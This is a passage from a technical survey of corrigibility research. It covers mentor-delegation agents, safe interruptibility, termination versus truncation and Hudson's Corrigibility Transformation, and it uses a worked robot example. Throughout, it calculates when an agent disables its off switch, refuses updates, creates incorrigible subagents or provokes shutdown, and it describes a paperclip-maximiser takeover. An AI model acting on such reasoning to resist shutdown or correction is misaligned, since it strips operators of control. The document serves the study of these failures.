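Cohen and colleagues say Kosoy's agent takes an action only after it has seen the mentor take it in the same state. The rule is looser than that, because the agent can act whenever its remaining hypotheses agree. Without the fifth step, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could force the agent to ask. Dropping such hypotheses carries a small risk of discarding the true one, at most $\eta(N-1)$ for $N$ hypotheses.

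Kosoy assumes finitely many states and actions, and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. The mentor must also be "sane". A sane mentor never takes an action that enters a trap, so every choice in state $s$ belongs to the set $\mathcal{A}^0(s)$ from the first section. In every state, the mentor must also have a probability above some $\varepsilon > 0$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. A sane mentor can otherwise be quite bad. Where there are no traps, someone who acts at random qualifies, and an agent that always delegated to that mentor would do no better than chance.

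Under these assumptions, and for $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the rescaled regret satisfies

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\gamma) \le C\,\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\Xi$ grows with the number of hypotheses (slightly faster than $N^{3/2}$), the number of actions, $1/\varepsilon$ and the cost of errors that aren't fatal. The number of delegations is typically of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Strictly, Kosoy bounds the probability that it is much larger than this. Leaving out the constants, if the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows from 10,000 steps to 100 million, regret falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and delegations rise from 10 to 100.

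The agent needs so few delegations because it learns from each one. It asks only when hypotheses with a combined probability of at least $\eta$ conflict with its plan, so it expects the mentor's choice to reduce its uncertainty by an amount proportional to at least $\eta\varepsilon$. It starts with a total uncertainty of $\ln N$, so it delegates at most about $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$ times on average. The designers let $\eta$ shrink as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, so they have to fix the discount factor $\gamma$ in advance.

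### Would a sane mentor leave the off switch alone?

We can apply the definition of a trap-free action to the robot example. With rescaled values and $\gamma$ approaching 1, disabling the switch is worth 1, because the one step's reward that it costs no longer counts. If the robot carries on for one step, it is still at work with probability 0.95 and can disable the switch then, but with probability 0.05 it is off for good. The best value it can still obtain is

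$$0.95 \cdot 1 + 0.05 \cdot 0 = 0.95$$

Switching itself off is worth 0 to the robot, so the only trap-free action is to disable the switch. A sane mentor must therefore disable it the first time the robot asks. A mentor who carries on without disabling it, or who uses a delegation to switch the robot off, violates the assumption that the mentor is sane.

This holds for any risk of permanent shutdown, however small, because the threshold, about 1.2% at a discount factor of 0.9, falls to 0 in the limit. Restarts only partly help. If the operators restart the robot with any positive probability per step, the off state is no longer a trap and the mentor may carry on. But with a restart probability of 0.5, a robot that carries on spends about 9% of its time switched off, so over a long enough horizon it loses more time than the one step it takes to disable the switch. Disabling the switch is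 then optimal, so a sane mentor must still do so with a probability above $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the operators appoint a mentor who leaves the switch alone anyway. The robot has two hypotheses. Under the first, its operators switch it off with probability 0.05 per step and the mentor disables the switch, as a sane mentor must. Under the second, nobody ever uses the switch and the mentor carries on. Whichever hypothesis the robot draws, its plan conflicts with the other, so it delegates. The mentor carries on instead of disabling the switch, so the robot's probability for the first hypothesis drops to zero. From then on the robot works without asking and leaves the switch alone, because it has wrongly concluded that its operators will never use it. With a discount factor of 0.99, its rescaled regret is about 0.82, which is close to the worst possible result on Kosoy's measure, even though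 the operators would call its behaviour good.

The designers could add a hypothesis in which the risk is 5% and the mentor carries on despite it. This mentor isn't sane, so the theorem no longer applies. If the algorithm still looked up the best action under this hypothesis, that action would be to disable the switch. Because the mentor would never do that, the robot would delegate. Once only this hypothesis remained, the robot would delegate at every step, so the switch would be safe but the robot would never learn to work alone.

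Changing the rewards is another way to make a cooperative mentor sane. The designers could credit the off state with a reward, or treat a state in which the operators have lost control as a trap in its own right by setting its reward to 0. In the long-run limit, the four combinations give these results:

| Reward per step in the off state | Reward per step after disabling the switch | What a sane mentor may do | What a sane mentor must sometimes do |
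|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Disable the switch | Disable the switch |
| 1 | 1 | Carry on, disable the switch or switch the robot off | Carry on |
| 0 | 0 | Anything, including sending the robot into the pit | Carry on |
| 1 | 0 | Carry on or switch the robot off | Carry on |

Penalising a disabled switch is not enough. If the off state is still worth 0, every course of action ends in a reward of 0 for ever, so no action destroys long-run value and even the pit is no longer a trap. The off state must also receive full credit. If it earns 0.99 per step and the reward after disabling the switch is 1, carrying on is worth 0.9995 in the limit, so the definition again excludes carrying on.

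Kosoy's theorem therefore guarantees good behaviour only as measured by the reward function, including whatever that function implies about shutdown. Every hypothesis has the same reward function, so the mentor can't correct that function by example. Kosoy's agent differs from designs in which the agent defers to people because it is uncertain what its goal should be.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues want a guarantee for environments more complicated than a finite list of states. Their agent, Mentee, considers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, together with a countable collection of policies that the mentor might be following. It asks when it expects to learn something from watching. Let $V_{m,k}$ be the amount of information that, $k$ steps ago, it expected to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. It hands over the current step with probability

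$$\beta = \sum_{m \ge 1} \; \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} \min\left\{1, \frac{c}{m} V_{m,k}\right\}$$

where $c$ is a constant that the designers choose. The formula includes the expectations from recent steps so that the mentor has a reasonable chance of keeping control for all $m$ steps, since some facts only emerge from a longer sequence of actions. The rule is close to the one for Inq, the strongly asymptotically optimal agent, except that Inq carries out its own expeditions. Whenever the mentor isn't in control, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward given its beliefs.

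Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee asking the mentor tends to 0, and that the value of Mentee's policy eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't keep expecting to learn a lot from the mentor forever. Once little remains to learn, it predicts the results of the mentor's policy accurately, and would switch to that policy if its own were worse. The proof doesn't require the mentor to be sane in Kosoy's sense, or even competent.

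The guarantee is also weaker than Kosoy's because, like asymptotic optimality, it doesn't account for traps the agent has already entered. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, a bad generalisation could still lead to its destruction.

They tested an approximate version in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and reward dispensers. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 in every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Mentee assumed that in each cell the mentor chose with equal probability among one or more of the four directions, which allows $15^{100}$ possible policies, and it planned six steps ahead.

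Over 20 runs, Mentee earned a higher average reward than its mentor and three agents designed to explore thoroughly, including Inq. Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee delegated about 6.7% of its steps to the mentor, who knew exactly where the traps were but nothing about finding rewards. This mentor was enough to keep Mentee out of traps. The grid had no off switch, and avoiding an absorbing state was always right.

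In the robot example, Mentee might disable the switch even if its mentor never does. It keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the environment, so seeing the mentor leave the switch alone teaches it nothing about the effects of disabling it. Suppose Mentee thinks disabling the switch will either work as described or break the robot for good. Carrying on is worth 6.90 and a successful attempt is worth 9, so it disables the switch if it thinks the probability of success is above about 77%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which only requires Mentee to do at least as well as a mentor who carries on.

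### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues have the agent ask a mentor for help whenever its situation differs too much from those in which it has already seen the mentor act. Their paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, begins with a simplified problem in which the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The payoff $\mu_t(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ causes no catastrophe at step $t$. The product of the payoffs over all $T$ steps is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor, who follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$.

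To learn anything about new situations, the agent has to assume that what is safe in one is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation. They describe each situation by $n$ numbers, so that any two have a distance, and assume that for some constant $L$

$$\left|\mu_t(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

If $s$ and $s'$ are close, using the mentor's choice from $s'$ in situation $s$ therefore does little harm. But Plaut and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, an agent that asks its mentor less and less often can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

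To see why, suppose an agent runs for a million steps and can ask 1,000 times. The situations fall into 30,000 groups, and in each group one of two actions is safe and the other slightly dangerous. Nothing the agent learns about one group applies to another. It can ask about at most 1,000 groups, so it has to guess in the rest, and it is wrong about half the time. If $L$ is 1, local generalisation allows a wrong action to carry an average risk of 1 in 120,000. After about 480,000 wrong actions, the agent has only about a 2% chance of having avoided catastrophe.

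The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a simple enough class. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. When the VC dimension is finite, they also require that the situations don't concentrate too heavily in a small region. They don't need this requirement when the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite.

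The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a check for familiarity. The agent uses the learning method to predict what the mentor would do, and occasionally asks the mentor at random to improve its predictions. Before taking the predicted action, the agent looks for an earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor took that same action. If no such situation is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the current one, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity check limits the loss from each mistake to about $L\epsilon$.

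Plaut and colleagues refine these bounds in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* and extend the result to environments where actions affect what happens next. With $n = 1$ and 100 million steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes that each carry a risk of at most $L/10{,}000$. The total risk is therefore at most about $L/100$, and it tends to 0 as the run gets longer. The total has to vanish, not just the average per step, because one fatal mistake can eliminate all the agent's remaining reward.

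The extended result allows states that the agent can't leave and never resets it. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so falling into a trap counts against the agent. If the total added risk is at most $R(T)$, this regret is at most $(T+1)\,R(T)$. Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

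Both are sublinear, but barely so when $n$ is large. For 100 million steps, again ignoring constants, the formula gives one million questions in one dimension and 43 million in ten.

Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation, must be given the class of policies, and depends on a perfect measure of distance between situations. Detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still a major open problem. Plaut lists the paper as under submission.

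### A robot that copies its mentor's restraint

Of these agents, the one that Plaut and colleagues propose comes closest to removing the conflict. It acts alone only if it has seen the mentor take the same action in a similar state, so if the mentor never disables the switch, the robot never does either. This holds for any reward function, because the algorithm doesn't use rewards. The mentor doesn't have to avoid shutdown, because the robot's regret is measured against a mentor who runs the same 5% risk at each step. Both can expect about 20 steps of work before the operators switch them off, so the robot has no regret. The same behaviour scored almost as badly as possible on Kosoy's measure.

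If the mentor sometimes disables the switch for maintenance, the robot need not learn to disable it at other times without asking. Carrying on and disabling the switch lead to entirely different states, so local generalisation requires any situation where the mentor disables the switch to be at least $1/L$ away from any where the mentor carries on. The algorithm sets $\epsilon$ to $T^{-1/(n+1)}$, which is below $1/L$ once $T$ exceeds $L^{n+1}$. With $L = 10$ and $n = 3$, that is 10,000 steps. In any longer run, the robot never treats an ordinary working day as similar to a maintenance session, so it never disables the switch on a working day without asking.

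This depends on how the designers describe actions and situations. If the available actions are movements of an arm, the mentor has made most of them thousands of times, and disabling the switch is a sequence of familiar movements. The robot's safety then depends on whether its measure of distance separates reaching for the switch from reaching for a parcel. The robot also copies the mentor's faults. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no mentor is almost always safe in it.

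The designers also have to decide whether shutdown is a catastrophe. If they count it as one, a mentor who carries on for $T$ steps avoids it with probability $0.95^T$, which tends to 0 as $T$ grows. The agent can easily match that probability, so the guarantee in the simplified problem no longer rules out the pit. The algorithm would behave as before, but the designers would lose their proof that it avoids real accidents.

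### Who starts the intervention?

An agent that can delegate decides for itself when to involve a person. The mentor chooses one or a few actions, and the agent then resumes control with the same goal. Shutdown is the operators' decision, and they often make it when the agent sees no reason to stop. A robot could consult its mentor about every doubtful action and still disable its off switch, if it was confident that this was a good idea.

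The operators can't count on the next question to give them a chance to stop the robot either, because all these agents are designed to ask less and less. At the rates Kosoy proves, ignoring constant factors, the agent delegates about one step in 1,000 over a horizon of 10,000 steps, and one in a million over 100 million steps. An agent with the wrong reward function has no reason to ask more often, since its questions are about the effects of actions or the mentor's behaviour, and it may predict both accurately while pursuing the wrong goal.

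Asking could still help at the moment of shutdown. If the robot's description of its situation includes where people are, a robot that asks in unfamiliar situations would have reason to ask when an operator first walks towards the switch. A mentor who stands aside would show it how to respond, and the robot could later do the same in similar situations without asking. But it can only learn this if the mentor answers before the operator reaches the switch, and if the operators either call off the shutdown or restart the robot afterwards.

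## Can training keep shutdown from affecting what the agent learns?

A robot that asks its mentor for help still judges shutdown by the reward it would lose. Other designs keep the same rewards but change the learning rule so that the robot's estimates never include that loss. This is possible because most learning agents estimate the value of each action from a record of what happened, rather than starting with a table of probabilities, and the designers decide how that record represents a shutdown.

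### How the record marks an ending

Many learning algorithms use "bootstrapping", which means that they improve one estimate with the help of another. Suppose the robot takes an action, earns a reward $r$ and reaches a state $s'$. The algorithm then moves its estimate for that action a little way towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \hat{V}(s')$$

where $\hat{V}(s')$ is its current estimate of the value of $s'$. If the run ended at that step, the target depends on the kind of ending. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination means that the agent reached a state in which there is no more reward to earn, so the target is $r$ alone. Truncation means that an arbitrary cutoff, such as a time limit, stopped a run that could have continued, so the target keeps its second term.

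Suppose the operators switch the robot off just after it has earned 1 at work. If the record marks this as termination, the target is 1. If it marks it as truncation and the algorithm's current estimate for being at work is 10, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With termination, one step in 20 has a target of only 1, and the estimate for carrying on settles at 6.90. With truncation, it settles at 10, as if the operators never used the switch. Disabling the switch is worth 9 in both cases, so the robot disables it only if the record marks shutdown as termination.

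The designers can still record a fall into the pit as termination, so the learning rule can treat the pit and the off state differently without any change to the rewards.

The distinction comes from work on time limits. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that if a task has no natural end, an algorithm should keep bootstrapping when a time limit, or anything else outside the environment, ends a training run early. In one test, a simulated one-legged robot trained in runs of only 200 time steps learned to hop for at least a million.

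They also describe a small problem in which mislabelling a time limit as termination hides a trap. An agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it can never go back and loses 1 in every later step. If the run terminates after a fixed number of steps and the agent knows how many are left, it does best by jumping on the last step. With truncation and a discount factor of 0.9, jumping would be worth 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, so the agent would stay. An agent that treats its own shutdown as the end of all reward may therefore do lasting damage just before it is shut down.

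A programmer who adds an off state to the environment would naturally mark it as termination, because *Gymnasium* ties termination to the state the agent reaches and truncation to time. If shutdown is marked as truncation instead, the algorithm also needs a value estimate for the right state. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes fast code for these calculations, warns that the next entry in the record belongs to a new run, so the program has to supply the continuation value separately. For the robot, this should be the value of being at work.

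Simpler fixes can fail. Suppose the operators use the switch mainly when the robot is heading for the pit, and the designers delete every run that ended in a switch-off. The remaining runs would make the shortcut look safe. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) considers turning off learning when someone presses the button, but objects that if this also ends the trial, the agent still collects less total reward.

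### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to build agents that learn neither to prevent nor to seek interruptions. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot may therefore learn to stay inside, although its designers consider the outside work more important.

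Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy rather than an event in the environment. Let $\pi$ be the agent's own policy and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ the one it follows when interrupted, which might tell it to stop moving. In state $s$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

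Here $I(s)$ determines whether there is a call to interrupt the agent, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys such a call at step $t$. The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$, the designers can let $\theta_t$ rise to 1 and $\pi$ still becomes asymptotically optimal, with its value calculated as if no more interruptions will come. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents and describes it more simply as learning a policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted the agent again.

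Two standard algorithms differ in this respect because they use different targets. After the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, the targets are

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning uses the best action available in $s'$, whatever the agent does next. It is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn the value of one policy while following another. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forced it. It is "on-policy", so it learns the value of its own behaviour, interruptions included.

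Orseau and Armstrong show the difference in an environment with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to the second state, earning 1 for the move and 1 for each step it stays there. Staying in the first state is worth 1.8 in total, and moving is worth 2. Suppose an interruption forces the agent back to the first state, for a reward of 0, at least half the time it is in the second. The move is then worth less than 1.75 to an agent that counts the interruptions. Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where it isn't interrupted, while Q-learning still learns that the move is worth 2.

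"Safe Sarsa" fixes Sarsa with a small change. Its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy in $s'$ instead of the action the interruption forced. The estimates then converge to the values they would reach without interruptions.

Suppose the operators in the robot example pause the robot instead of shutting it down. On each step, there is a 0.2 probability that they make it stand still, which earns 0. Under Sarsa, carrying on has a value of 8.2 if the robot keeps working. This is less than the 9 for disabling the switch, so the robot learns to disable it. Under Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, carrying on has a value of 10, so the robot learns to leave the switch alone.

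### What the proof requires

For these results, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the environment is finite and communicating, and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often while its own policy explores less and less. Like other agents that explore thoroughly, a Q-learning robot will therefore eventually try disabling a switch within its reach, even though it doesn't learn to prefer doing so.

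The agent must also ignore some interruptions. If the operators always stopped the robot at the entrance to the shortcut, it would never find out what lies beyond, and its estimate of the value of entering would be a guess. Truncation has the same weakness because bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, as Pardo and colleagues note. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to the state and $c$ is a constant of at most 1. With $c = 1$, the agent ignores one interruption in ten after 100 visits and one in 100 after 10,000. Those rates may be acceptable for routine pauses, but not for interruptions meant to stop the robot from going over a cliff. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether $\theta_t$ can rise faster.

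The theorem does not cover permanent shutdown, because its guarantee concerns what the agent has learned after unlimited further experience, and an agent that is permanently shut down has no further experience.

A robot can't learn from its own permanent shutdown. The loss of future reward can therefore affect its choices only if it trains on other runs that ended in shutdown, for example in a simulator, or if it predicts the shutdown. Designers can address the first case by recording shutdowns as truncation, but prediction is harder to control.

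### The 2017 gridworld tests

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two deep reinforcement learning agents of the time in small grids. In one grid, the agent had to walk down a corridor to a goal worth 50, losing 1 per step. Half the time, one cell in the corridor held the agent in place until the run ended. A button off the direct path disabled this mechanism, so the agent could get more reward by taking the detour. The experimenters wanted the agent to ignore the button.

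The on-policy agent, A2C, learned to press the button. As Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts, the off-policy agent, Rainbow, did not. To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow slightly. When an interruption replaced the agent's chosen move, left, with a move up, the program had to record the move up. Otherwise the agent would have learned that moving left often fails in that cell, and would again have treated the interruption as part of the environment.

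Another grid showed a drawback of off-policy learning. The agent could collect gold worth 50, and on the way it could drink whisky for an extra reward of 5, after which it moved at random 90% of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky because its value estimates assumed it would then walk straight to the gold, which it no longer could. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow a Sarsa update instead, it learned to avoid the whisky. A learning rule that doesn't account for an operator's override can also fail to account for real damage to the agent's control of its own actions.

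### The Corrigibility Transformation

A more recent design, from Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), lets the agent take updates to its goal into account but removes its reason to avoid them. An update is any change to the agent's goal that comes through a proper channel, and shutdown is treated as an update that gives the agent the goal of shutting down immediately. The design has three steps.

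1. Give the agent a free way to refuse. Every action comes in two versions, one that refuses any update arriving in that step and one that accepts it.
2. Estimate $Q_G(s, a_{\text{refuse}})$, the long-run value of action $a$ under the original goal $G$ if the agent refuses.
3. Reward the agent with that value whichever version it chooses, and add a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts. Set the discount factor to 0, so that it considers only this immediate reward.

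The new reward for action $a$ is therefore

$$R_C(s, a) = Q_G(s, a_{\text{refuse}}) + \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if the agent accepts updates} \\ 0 & \text{if it refuses} \end{cases}$$

The table below shows the values for the robot with the original permanent shutdown and a bonus of 0.1. The middle column applies if the robot refuses all later updates.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
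|---|---|---|
| Carry on and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Carry on and accept | 9.55 | 10.1 |
| Disable the switch and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot would carry on working and refuse to shut down. It wouldn't spend resources on disabling the switch, because refusing protects its goal without using any. After the transformation, it still carries on working but accepts the shutdown to get the bonus. The robot continues to take the future into account through the estimates in $Q_G$, so it doesn't become short-sighted about its work.

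Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same in a world where proper signals never changed its goal. The transformed goal meets this definition as long as the original goal doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself. Hudson also proves that the agent performs as well as before until a signal arrives, provided the environment doesn't react to which goal the agent has.

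The definition concerns the agent's motive for an action, not the action's effect on the switch. Suppose disabling the switch freed some power and let the robot earn 1.2 per step afterwards. Disabling it would then be worth 10.8, and the transformed robot would do it. Its goal would still count as corrigible, because the robot would do the same if no signal could change its goal. Hudson notes a related weakness: the transformation doesn't discourage actions that block updates without reducing the agent's reward, so developers have to make sure that disrupting the channel reduces it.

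The transformation also doesn't make a bad goal good. In *defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson imagines a corrigible machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine would still attempt a takeover, though people could halt it by saying "please stop", as long as the takeover wasn't instantaneous.

### Agents that the agent creates

An agent might also build helpers or a successor. Everitt and colleagues warn in their literature review that these subagents may keep running after the operators shut down the original, and may create more subagents. A corrigible agent could have a reason to build incorrigible ones, since they may take fewer resources to train and nobody can change their goals later.

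Hudson extends the free refusal from an agent's own updates to those of every agent descended from it, so an update needs the approval of the agent concerned and all its predecessors. An agent that can protect its helpers' goals by refusing updates has less reason to build helpers that resist them. To remove the remaining reason, designers penalize every action that creates an agent without these properties by more than the creator could gain from it.

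This works only if the designers know which actions create such agents. A large penalty also gives the agent a strong reason to look for a loophole, such as creating a helper that doesn't count as an agent under the definition. Hudson acknowledges both problems and describes this part of the model as more stylised.

### Two experiments with the transformation

Hudson's first experiment adapts the gridworld with the button. On its way to the goal, the agent had to cross two tiles, one that sent a proper shutdown signal and one that sent an improper one. Each tile had a 90% chance of sending its signal. The agent could disable either tile by pressing a button, and it could also refuse the proper signal without penalty. The agent was meant to disable only the improper tile and accept a proper shutdown.

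Hudson trained five versions of the agent 64 times each. When both tiles were active at the start, the results were:

| Version | Accepted shutdown | Refused proper signal | Disabled proper tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility Transformation | 89% | 0% | 3% |

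The agent that couldn't refuse shutdown usually avoided it by disabling the tile instead. The transformed agent accepted almost every proper signal, since only 90% of crossings produced one. When the proper tile was inactive, it reached the goal in every run.

The comparison with the large reward is less informative, because that agent clearly hadn't learned its best policy. It would have earned 128 for shutting down and only 32 for reaching the goal, yet it seldom shut down. All five versions had started with 512 practice runs in which they took only refusing actions. The transformation adds its bonus at every step in which the agent accepts, whether or not a signal arrives, while the other agents were rewarded only for an actual shutdown. The experiment therefore shows both that the transformed reward has the right incentives and that it is easier to learn.

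The second experiment tested whether the agent would accept modification. The agent earned 1 for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. If it picked a supervised unripe fruit, there was a 90% chance it would receive a signal that would replace its policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted between 95% and 98% of the updates, depending on how common fruit was, while the standard agent accepted about 5%. With a large reward for accepting, the agent accepted 96% of updates when fruit was plentiful, almost as many as the transformed agent, but only 74% when fruit was scarce.

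The agent that couldn't refuse avoided the supervised fruit. In the grids with the most fruit, it picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruit, compared with 7.82 for the standard agent. It also picked fewer ripe ones. Taking away the agent's ability to refuse thus made it avoid situations in which people would correct it.

Hudson contrasts the transformation with safe interruptibility, which specifies a policy instead of a goal. Hudson says safe interruptibility works only if the agent's states exclude the agent itself and the shutdown signals. The claim about signals seems too strong, because Orseau and Armstrong let interruptions depend on anything the agent observes, including a message from an operator. But their agent does not represent its own program as something others can change, while Hudson's states include the agent's current goal.

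Both designs share the practical difficulty that the agent has to ignore some calls to stop in order to learn. Orseau and Armstrong's agent does this to learn what would happen without an interruption. Hudson's agent learns the value of refusing, so it needs experience of refusals that work, and Hudson suggests letting it refuse with a small probability during training. Some of this experience can come from steps in which no signal arrives, because accepting and refusing then have the same result. The rest has to come from a simulator or from real operators whose instructions the agent disregards.

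### Can the agent foresee a shutdown that its training left out?

In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that safe interruptibility changes only what happens after an actual interruption. A sufficiently intelligent agent could realise, before anyone had interrupted it, that it must keep running to reach its goal. For example, a robot might read in its manual that operators switch off one machine in 20 at each step. If it plans with that shutdown rate, it values carrying on at 6.90 and disables the switch, even if every shutdown in its training record was marked as truncation. Yudkowsky adds that an advanced agent that knew about the code making it interruptible would have no reason to keep that code.

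Orseau and Armstrong's paper already contained a partial answer. They study an ideal agent, based on one by Lattimore and Hutter, that considers every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. It checks a fixed list of models in order, plans with the first that fits its experience, and sometimes explores at random. They prove that, with a modified exploration schedule, this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense of asymptotic optimality if it obeys calls to stop at step $t$ with probability $1 - 1/\log(t+1)$, which means it would still ignore about 7% of them after a million steps.

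An agent can therefore plan far ahead and remain safely interruptible. But this agent always plans as if it will carry out its own policy, much like the "ignorant" agent that doesn't foresee changes to its program. Its models describe only the environment, and interruptions are treated as part of the agent, so the models leave them out. If the operators cut the power instead of overriding the agent's actions, the off state is part of the environment, and an accurate model would include it.

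The transformation answers the objection differently, by allowing the agent to foresee the shutdown. A transformed robot can know that the risk is 5% per step and still prefer to carry on and accept shutdown, since its reward depends on what would happen if it refused. It also has no reason to remove the code. It receives its reward after choosing an action but before the action takes effect, and it gives no weight to later rewards. Hudson has shown this only in theory and in small gridworlds, and says that tests on large language models are still needed.

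The answer also depends on whether refusing actually prevents shutdown. If the robot learns that its operators sometimes cut the power after it refuses, the value of carrying on and refusing falls below 10. Disabling the switch is worthwhile once the risk of shutdown exceeds about 1.2% per step, so the transformed robot disables it if the operators would override more than about a quarter of its refusals. The robot always accepts shutdown in deployment, so it wouldn't discover these overrides by trying to refuse, but it could predict them if it had an accurate model of its operators.

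## Can shutdown be valued so that the agent neither avoids nor seeks it?

The Corrigibility Transformation gives an agent a small extra reward for accepting shutdown. Designers can also set the value of the off state so that the agent gains nothing by avoiding or causing shutdown. In the robot example, an off-state reward between about 0.68 and 1.17 per step has this effect.

A fixed setting can fail as the robot learns. Suppose the designers choose a reward of 1 per step, and the robot later finds a faster route, so that work gives it 2 per step instead of 1. Carrying on is now worth

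$$V = 2 + 0.9\,(0.95\,V + 0.05 \cdot 10), \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{2.45}{0.145} \approx 16.9$$

Disabling the switch is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the robot disables it. If work yields less value than the designers expected, the robot may switch itself off instead.

| Reward per step at work | Carry on | Disable the off switch | Switch itself off | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.62 | 7.2 | 9 | Switch itself off |
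| 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Carry on |
| 2 | 16.9 | 18 | 9 | Disable |

When work gives a reward of 2 per step, the window runs from about 1.36 to 2.34. This doesn't overlap with the original window, so no single setting works both before and after the robot's discovery. The window is also narrower for a more far-sighted robot. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an off-state reward of 1, the robot leaves the switch alone only while work gives it between about 0.94 and 1.01 per step. If the reward for work rises by much more than 1%, the robot disables the switch.

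### Telling a shutdown from an accident

If a designer credited both the off state and the pit because they are equivalent in the robot's model, the robot would become careless. Suppose the shortcut gives a reward of 1.5 for one step but leads to the pit with probability 0.2. If the off state earns 1 per step and the pit earns 0, carrying on is worth 10 and taking the shortcut once is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 8.7, so the robot avoids the shortcut. If the pit also earns 1 per step, the shortcut is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.5, so the robot takes it.

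The credit must therefore depend on who caused the ending. If the designers give it only when the operators use the switch, the robot can no longer earn it by switching itself off, but it might still provoke the operators into switching it off.

This rule can also encourage accidents. Imagine that the operators watch the shortcut, and nine times out of ten they manage to switch the robot off before it falls into the pit. The robot collects the credit each time, so the shortcut is worth

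$$1.5 + 0.9\,(0.8 \cdot 10 + 0.18 \cdot 10) = 10.32$$

This is more than the 10 for carrying on, so the robot takes the shortcut because its operators are careful.

The credit should instead equal what the robot would have earned if the operators had not intervened. A robot about to fall into the pit would have earned nothing, so it gets no credit, and the shortcut is again worth only 8.7. If the operators switch off a robot while it is working, it gets the full value of working.

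### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote the work on safe interruptibility, proposed paying an agent back exactly what shutdown costs it. Soares and colleagues developed the idea in *Corrigibility* under the name "utility indifference". They combine a normal utility function $U_N$, which covers the agent's task, with a second function $U_S$, which rewards shutting down:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + \theta & \text{if someone presses it} \end{cases}$$

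The correction $\theta$ is the difference between what the agent expects in the two cases:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}]$$

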